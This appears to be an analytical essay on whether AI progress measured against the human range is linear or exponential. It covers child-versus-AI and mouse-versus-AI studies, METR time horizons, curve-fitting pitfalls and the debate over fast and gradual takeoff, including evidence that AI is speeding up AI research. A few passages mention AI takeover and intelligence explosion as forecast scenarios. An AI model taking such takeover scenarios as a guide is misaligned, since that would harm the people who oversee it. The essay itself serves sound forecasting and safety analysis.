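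*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of those programs with 52 children aged six to ten on 40 of the tasks. On average, the children earned 0.605 of the available points (standard deviation 0.148) and the programs earned 0.341 (standard deviation 0.081). The two groups did about equally well on the two simplest levels, which involved reaching food in the open and choosing the better of two visible rewards. The children did much better on the other eight levels, although both groups struggled with tools.

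The best program scored 0.490, which was better than about a fifth of the children if their scores followed a bell curve. The average program was near the bottom of the children's range. The children had twice as long for each task, but they had seen only a two-minute video and some practice rounds, whereas one of the two best programs had trained for 70 million steps. Comparing scores can therefore give a very different picture of the same contest from comparing training examples.

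*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gave language models the same 40 tasks as the children, and the models did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed some of the easiest tasks but never outperformed the ten best competition programs. Their poor performance was partly due to clumsy controls. The models had to write short commands such as "turn 180 degrees" and saw a new picture only after each command finished, so they could turn straight past the food without seeing it. They could also give at most 30 sets of commands per task. These results are much too old to describe today's models, but they provide a baseline for a future record of progress.

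These comparisons included no animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes newer features, such as food dispensers and sign boards, that let researchers reproduce more animal experiments. It also reports tests that included a program moving at random, which is a sensible way to find the score that requires no ability.

Two other projects involve real mice. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), mice and learning programs had to reach a goal while avoiding a predator. The standard programs took 7.09 steps on average and the mice took 14.04. But mice are cautious, and when the researchers trained a program to avoid risk, it took 13.89 steps. The standard programs balanced speed and safety differently from the mice, so their lower step count doesn't show that they were twice as able. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes a contest based on a mouse foraging experiment, in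 which programs received greyscale images of only 86 by 155 pixels to approximate a mouse's eyesight.

The most useful study would combine these designs by testing mice or monkeys, ordinary adults, experts and several generations of machines on one task, with a score that has a true zero and no ceiling near human level. Precision in judging numbers is one candidate, since comparable figures already exist for monkeys and students. Many old programs still run, so researchers could test systems from 2019, 2024 and 2026 under identical conditions and plot their scores against release date.

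Even this would establish the shape of progress only for that task.

### Following machines well past the best human

The table's linear and exponential models differ most above human level. Suppose the human range is as wide as Alexander's and AI takes three years to cross it. Going from the best human's score to ten times that score would then take five more years with exponential growth and 36 with linear growth. Data that stopped at the best human's score would show almost none of this difference.

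Chess has the longest such record, but its ratings are logarithmic and draws increasingly hide the gains. Tasks with a physical measure of success would be better. For example, researchers could ask AI to rewrite a program and measure how many times faster the new version runs. This would work only while the program can still be made faster.

Human working time will be hard to extend in this way. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and paying people to attempt tasks that take months would be expensive. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length as it does now. Difficulty could level off again among longer tasks, making horizons shoot up without much improvement in the AI, or it could rise steeply, making them seem to stall.

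### Reporting more than the average person

Testing the narrow-range premise also requires separate scores for weak and strong people, which an average hides. METR typically has about four attempts per task and combines the successful times into one geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead. A statistician who works with METR estimated, in a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, that only about five of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who did them.

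Suppose people take between 50 and 72 minutes on one task and between 15 and 240 minutes on another. Both ranges have a geometric mean of one hour, but the width ratio, the slowest time divided by the fastest, is 1.44 for the first and 16 for the second. An AI whose speed doubles each year would cross the human range in about six months on the first task and four years on the second.

A baseline should therefore report every attempt, including failures, and describe who the participants were and how much they had practised. Researchers should also reward participants for doing well. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares the success rates of people and AI at each task length to find the length at which they are equal. With METR's existing human results, that length was an implausible 444 billion minutes. Assuming that well-motivated people could do about twice as well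 on the longest tasks reduced it to 35.9 minutes. The projected date for human-level horizons moved much less, from early to late 2026. Projected dates can evidently be more robust than horizon estimates, but nobody could estimate a width ratio from a baseline this sensitive to assumptions about motivation.

### Comparing the fits fairly

Once researchers have a unit and a record, they often compare the curves by their *likelihoods*, the probability that each model gives to the observed results. A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit past data better, so researchers should either penalize the extra parameters or test the curve on data not used to fit it.

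Both models also have to predict the same quantity before their likelihoods can be compared. Suppose one researcher models exponential growth in the horizon y by fitting a straight line to ln y, while another fits a straight line to y. The first model's probability density for ln y has to be divided by y to give a density for y. It is simpler to judge both models by how well they predict the original successes and failures, which are the same whether the horizon is expressed as y or ln y.

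The choice of scale can greatly affect which curve appears to fit better. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to time horizons in ordinary units, and its average squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential that METR fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. In ordinary units, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute one, so the comparison favors whichever curve best fits the few strongest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits weren't directly comparable.

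Later data provide a better test. An S-curve's growth starts to slow when it reaches half its ceiling, and Ge and colleagues put that point in June 2025. The longest horizon was about one hour that March and three hours that August, so their curve should level off between two and six hours. By November 2026 the best public model had reached 27 hours. That S-curve was wrong, though one with a higher ceiling and a later turning point could still be right. They also proposed a version that multiplies separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning. They proved that a series of such curves can look exponential until the last one levels off, so past exponential growth doesn't guarantee another breakthrough.

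To test whether progress is linear or exponential, researchers have to hold out all the data after a certain date and predict it from the earlier data. Nguyen and Fithian held out task families instead. They fitted their models to about four fifths of the families, predicted the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. Their models beat the older method on all 12 measures they used, which is good evidence that the models measure horizons better. But this doesn't test the shape of growth, because the models never use release dates.

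*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared its four curves by leaving out individual results, and their scores differed by at most about six points. Leaving out scattered results mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in past data. The paper's "linear" curve is linear in the logarithm of task length, so it is exponential in hours. Its scoring close to the accelerating curves therefore doesn't support linear growth in hours.

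Repeated attempts at the same task can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if a model's attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Ten attempts by one model at one task therefore carry much less information than ten attempts at different tasks, and a likelihood that treats them as equally informative will understate the uncertainty.

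Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by committing in advance to a unit, a curve and a date for checking it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee found that forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January were, after only a month, much too conservative about software engineering. This failure is informative because the forecasts were already on record. Someone who chooses a logarithmic axis after noticing that it straightens the line can't learn from a failed forecast in this way.

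### How soon a speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly benchmark scores would reveal a sudden change of pace. In a typical run, they generated 600 simulated models over a decade and 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores near 0% or 100%. At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, the models began improving twice as fast.

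The researchers then estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone and fitted two straight lines, using an algorithm to find where the first ended and the second began. They counted a speed-up as detected if the later line was steeper by more than a set factor. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, detecting a doubling of the pace took two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

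But the method often raised false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it did so 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there were a 10% chance of a real speed-up and the method always caught it, an alarm would be right about 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

The simulations also assume that noise follows a bell curve and that progress changes pace abruptly on a single date. Statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the noise in real scores follows a bell curve. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more continuous. Exponential growth on the index would be continuous, with its slope doubling gradually over a full doubling time, but the method would fit it with two connected straight lines.

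On real data, the method put the corner in April 2024, with gains of 0.352 points a year before it and 0.689 after. This 1.95-fold increase is just under the twofold threshold. A corner alone is not enough to distinguish a sudden change from a smooth exponential. If the growth were exponential, the slope should have kept rising after 2024, whereas a single change of pace would produce a new straight line.

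## What this means for fast and gradual takeoff

A change in the pace of AI progress matters most for predictions about takeoff. People who argue about whether takeoff will be fast or gradual often define those terms differently, so the same forecast can be fast by one definition and gradual by another.

### What people mean by "fast"

Yudkowsky's definition concerns elapsed time. In 2008 he expected AI to go from around human level to far beyond it in weeks or hours.

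Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it doesn't. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has recently grown by around 3%. The table shows two invented economies that both double in year five.

| Year | Growth, economy A | Growth, economy B |
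|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 45% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Economy A has already doubled by the end of year four, so its takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Economy B has grown by only a third, so its takeoff is fast, and its people get much less warning.

Others use "fast" to mean a jump above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals.

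Takeoff can be quick without any jump. In a 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still very steep. He adds that a gradual takeoff is in one sense faster than a sudden one. If both end on the same date, AI is more capable at every earlier date in the gradual takeoff.

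### How smooth growth can feel sudden

If the best human score is 10% higher than the worst, an AI that doubles its score every year takes about 50 days to go from one to the other. Suppose people score between 100 and 110, and the leading AI, tested each January, scores 30, 60, 120 and 240. AI ranks below everyone at the second test and above everyone at the third, even though its score doubled that year, as in every other year.

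A fast crossing of the human range is not in itself a fast takeoff. On this trend, AI takes 3.3 years after passing the best person to become ten times as able, and ten years to become a thousand times as able. These times depend only on the growth rate, unless "far beyond human" is defined as a certain number of human ranges. If it meant ten more steps, each proportionally as large as the gap between the weakest person and the best, AI would get there in about 1.4 years, with 2.6 times the best person's score.

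Even that is much longer than a few weeks. If AI became ten times as able every four weeks, it would improve ten-trillion-fold in a year. Yudkowsky's timescale therefore requires either a jump or a rising growth rate, however narrow the human range is.

### The argument from a narrow range

The case for fast takeoff runs roughly like this:

1. The human range is narrow compared with the distance AI covers in a year by the time it gets there.
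2. Nothing about human level slows AI down.
3. Ability can go far above the best human.
4. AI keeps improving quickly above human level.
5. Therefore AI will go from below nearly everyone to far above everyone in a short time.

Brain measurements suggest that the human range is narrow in hardware, with people differing by a factor of about two. But this argument holds only if crossing the range takes little engineering effort, and the similarity of human brains is poor evidence for that.

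Progress from training language models on human writing seemed to stall for a while, but other kinds of training kept the models improving. Human level has therefore been at most a temporary obstacle.

Chess and Go programs show that performance at some tasks can go far beyond the best human, and few people in this debate doubt that the same is true of intelligence. The case for a fast takeoff also depends on AI continuing to improve quickly past the human level, which is harder to establish. A narrow human range is no evidence that it will, since the range measures how much people differ and not how hard it is to surpass them.

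### The argument from slow crossings

The case for gradual takeoff starts from what machines have done:

1. Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, and language models have taken years on broad tests.
2. General ability will behave like these tasks, or like a combination of them.
3. AI will keep improving at about the pace it has so far.
4. Therefore AI will take years or decades to pass through human level and go far beyond it.

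Tasks on which AI crossed the human range slowly are easier to find in the record than tasks on which it crossed quickly, but the slow crossings certainly happened. Crossings tend to take even longer when a task combines skills at which AI is unevenly good.

The assumption of a steady pace is the weak point. A chess program that beats the world champion is no better than its predecessor at writing chess programs, so passing human level at chess didn't affect how fast chess programs improved. But an AI that passes human level at AI research can help build its successor. The old records are therefore a reasonable guide to progress only until AI does much of that research.

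The arguments for fast and gradual takeoff could both be partly right. AI could spend years crossing the human range and then improve far beyond it quickly once AI becomes good enough at research.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued about takeoff for years, including in a series of published conversations in 2021. Christiano expected someone to build very powerful AI before anyone built incredibly powerful AI. He thought the weaker kind might raise world economic growth to 50% a year, and that it would probably take years to get from there to 100%.

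Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought someone might discover a new kind of AI that worked far better than deep learning, the method behind today's systems. A graph of ability against computing power would then show a jump. According to Astral Codex Ten, their most debated evidence was the step from chimps to humans. Lemurs, gibbons, chimps and *Homo erectus* all seem like roughly the same sort of animal, but *Homo sapiens* eventually went to the moon.

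Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for skill at technology, whereas AI companies try to make every generation of AI useful. Chimps might have been much better at human work if evolution had selected for it all along. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what a chimp-sized brain could do if it were designed for human jobs.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought such a brain might be unable to do even 20% of human tasks. A human brain has only about three times as many synapses (connections between neurons). If AI is similar, a model three times as large might be able to do all the tasks. Training it would take about ten times as much computing power, because larger models also need more training data. AI companies could add that much quickly without any jump in the underlying trend.

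In 2021 Christiano also put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. The result shows that progress came sooner than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show that progress jumped. A participant in a later online discussion reread part of their debate and thought Christiano had done slightly better overall, since he had predicted more investment and revenue before human-level AI and smoother progress in coding. The participant found Yudkowsky hard to grade because he had mostly avoided confident predictions.

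Christiano's latest forecasts show that someone who believes in gradual takeoff can still expect it to be fast. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that such short timelines remain outliers, even among people who worry about AI takeover.

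### What the straight line changes

If the human range is narrow, linear progress within it is no reason to expect linear progress above it. But the time AI took to cross the range still limits how fast any exponential growth can be.

The table shows how long AI would take to go from the best human's level to ten times that level if it kept growing exponentially at the same rate as within the human range.

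| Width ratio of the human range | After a 40-year crossing | After a 3-year crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 40 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 20 years | 1.5 years |

A narrow human range can explain why forty years of exponential progress looked linear, but that exponential is too slow for a fast takeoff unless something later raises the growth rate.

This reasoning doesn't apply directly to chess ratings, because they are logarithmic.

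### Why exponential growth is not an explosion

Even fast exponential growth isn't what I. J. Good meant by an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Felten's post for Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. Its balance grows exponentially, but its owner never suddenly becomes unimaginably rich. Computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold at 60% a year, but the effects on society have been fairly gradual.

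An explosion requires a rising growth rate. In the example below, AI capability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year in every case. It then gains 1 each year under linear growth and doubles every year under exponential growth. Under accelerating growth, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Level reached | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
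| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.8 years |
| 8 | 7 years | 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 32 | 31 years | 5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,024 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 4.5 years |

Exponential and accelerating growth reach level 4 only about two months apart, but they reach level 1,024 five and a half years apart. The accelerating curve would reach infinity after exactly five years, so in reality something would have to slow it before then.

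Whether AI research produces this kind of growth depends on how much more research better AI does per year and how much harder, if at all, each improvement is to find than the last. For example, each doubling of ability might take twice as much research as the one before.

- If each doubling of ability also doubles the research done per year, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
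- If it multiplies research by 2.5, each doubling takes 2/2.5, or 80%, of the previous time. This is the accelerating case in the table.
- If it multiplies research by only 1.5, each doubling takes a third longer than the last, and growth slows down.

Felten suspected that designing machines might be like chess, where ratings rose linearly as inputs improved exponentially. If the speed of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow with time T like T · log(T), barely faster than linearly. For example, an AI that gains 1 point a year at level 2 would gain only 10 a year at level 1,024, so its yearly growth would fall from 50% to about 1%.

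Felten's estimate depends on using chess rating as the measure of output. On the odds scale, chess strength grew roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. If the speed of improvement were proportional to intelligence to the power 0.6, intelligence would eventually grow like T^2.5. That is much faster than Felten's estimate but still not exponential, so the analogy with chess counts against an intelligence explosion on either scale. However, nobody has shown that AI research has the same returns as looking further ahead in a board game.

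### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on this feedback comes from the AI company Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks studying its internal data. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

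METR attributes around 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

METR's estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a steeper line can mean a higher growth rate. On the index's original scale, doubling the gain of 0.55 units a year would raise growth from 73% to 200% a year. An explosion would require such increases to continue, because a single lasting doubling of the yearly gain would only produce a faster exponential.

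METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who said the redacted report "is missing too much". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

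Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the company meets it when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible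 that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose algorithms normally supply 60% of it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply 160% of the old total, which means improving about 2.7 times as fast. (Cotra's own range is 2 to 3.)
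2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work increases, it has to increase by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the work has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it has now increased about tenfold.

She notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up. METR considered those reports very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's.

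Cotra's calculation assumes that extra work can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe how far this is true with a parameter called ρ. Cotra's assumption is ρ = 0, while Davidson used ρ = −0.5 in 2023. With equal weights on work and experiments, and no extra computing power, research would speed up as follows:

| Increase in researchers' work | Speed-up if ρ = 0 | Speed-up if ρ = −0.5 |
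|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 times |

The two assumptions give similar results now and very different ones later, so a twofold speed-up can't show which is right. Davidson (2026) makes a similar point in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks Anthropic's results count against the most extreme view, that extra work barely helps without extra computing power, but don't test the more moderate view that computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

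A growth rate can also rise without any feedback. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold, even if neither company was speeding up.

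The same could happen to an average of AI skills. If one skill starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, their average grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. METR's figure comes from a single company, so it doesn't mix companies, but it still mixes skills.

### Forecasts that use the human range

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model ranked AI systems by *effective compute*, the computing power needed to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. He asked how much more effective compute an AI would need to do all human jobs than to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

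Davidson estimated how much more compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. If people of low ability can do about 20% of jobs, and brain size is a fair guide to compute, the increase is less than tenfold. Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to doubt this comparison with humans: AI could already write coherent essays that some people couldn't. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had also taken about a hundredfold increase in compute, and going from 20% of jobs to all of them seemed like a larger improvement. Davidson settled on a range from tenfold to a billionfold, with about ten-thousandfold most likely.

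He expected effective compute to grow roughly tenfold a year at first, so without AI helping with the research, each factor of ten in the gap would add about a year to takeoff. A gap as narrow as the one between human brains would take less than a year to cross. In his central forecast, where AI does help with the research, takeoff lasted about three years, and AI far better than people followed within another year. He expected human-level AI in 2043, which now looks very late to many forecasters.

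The takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, measures *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments, in standard deviations among human researchers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) traces the model's method back through Davidson to Moravec and Kurzweil. Under one setting that its readers have discussed, each three standard deviations make a researcher's ideas 3.7 times as good. A one-in-a-thousand researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, would then have ideas 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's, and an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good.

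ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, reports that the model has AI gain three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. AI would therefore go from a median researcher's taste to that of one in a thousand in a year. The forecasters call a projection of this trend "linear", and it is linear in standard deviations, but the quality of ideas grows 3.7-fold a year. Here too, whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale.

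The evidence for that conversion comes from within the human range. In a survey of 12 people, each standard deviation was worth about as much near the top of the profession as between the median and the top. The conversion is untested at nine standard deviations above the median, because there are no such researchers to survey. The model limits how good taste can get, so taste improves more slowly well above human level, but that limit is also an estimate.

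Another way to extend the human scale is by rank. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers both rank and standard deviations, and leans towards standard deviations because rank may understate gains near the top of the human range and beyond it. On a bell curve, going from one in 10 to one in 100 is a gain of about one standard deviation, but going from one in 100,000 to one in a million is only about half that. An AI that took the same time over each tenfold step in rank would therefore seem to be slowing down when measured in standard deviations.

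After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Its simple projection of research taste had AI able to replace all the researchers in July or September 2027. In the median run of its full model that matched METR's estimate, AI already had a median researcher's taste in September 2026.

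That starting point is open to doubt. In a test of whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer, Claude Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and no other leading model clearly beat chance. The test covers just one part of research taste, and Anthropic has since released a newer model.

The forecast also depends on taste improving equally fast in work that is hard to check. ronbodkin separated the skill of predicting which small experiments will work at full scale from the skill of judging whether a result is valuable. If both improve by three standard deviations a year, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year, it arrives in February 2029.

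METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't forecast takeoff because it treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. METR cautioned that takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient. Naam thinks forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely too heavily on tidy benchmark tasks. thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

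### Whether takeoff has begun

By Christiano's test, takeoff hasn't begun, because world output has not come close to doubling in any recent four-year period. At 3% annual growth, it takes about 23 years to double. AI already speeds up programming and mathematics, and some people say this means takeoff has started, but they are measuring research rather than the world economy.

If the forecasts for 2027 are right and the economy responds quickly, takeoff could still be fast by Christiano's test. If output first doubled within a single year in 2029, takeoff would count as slow only if output had also doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. With growth of 3% in both 2025 and 2026, the economy would have to grow by an average of 37% a year in 2027 and 2028.

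AI could go far beyond human ability within months, but businesses may take much longer to put it to use, since they have to build factories and reorganise work. World output could therefore still take four years to double. Christiano's test would classify this takeoff as slow, even though it would be far quicker than he expected.
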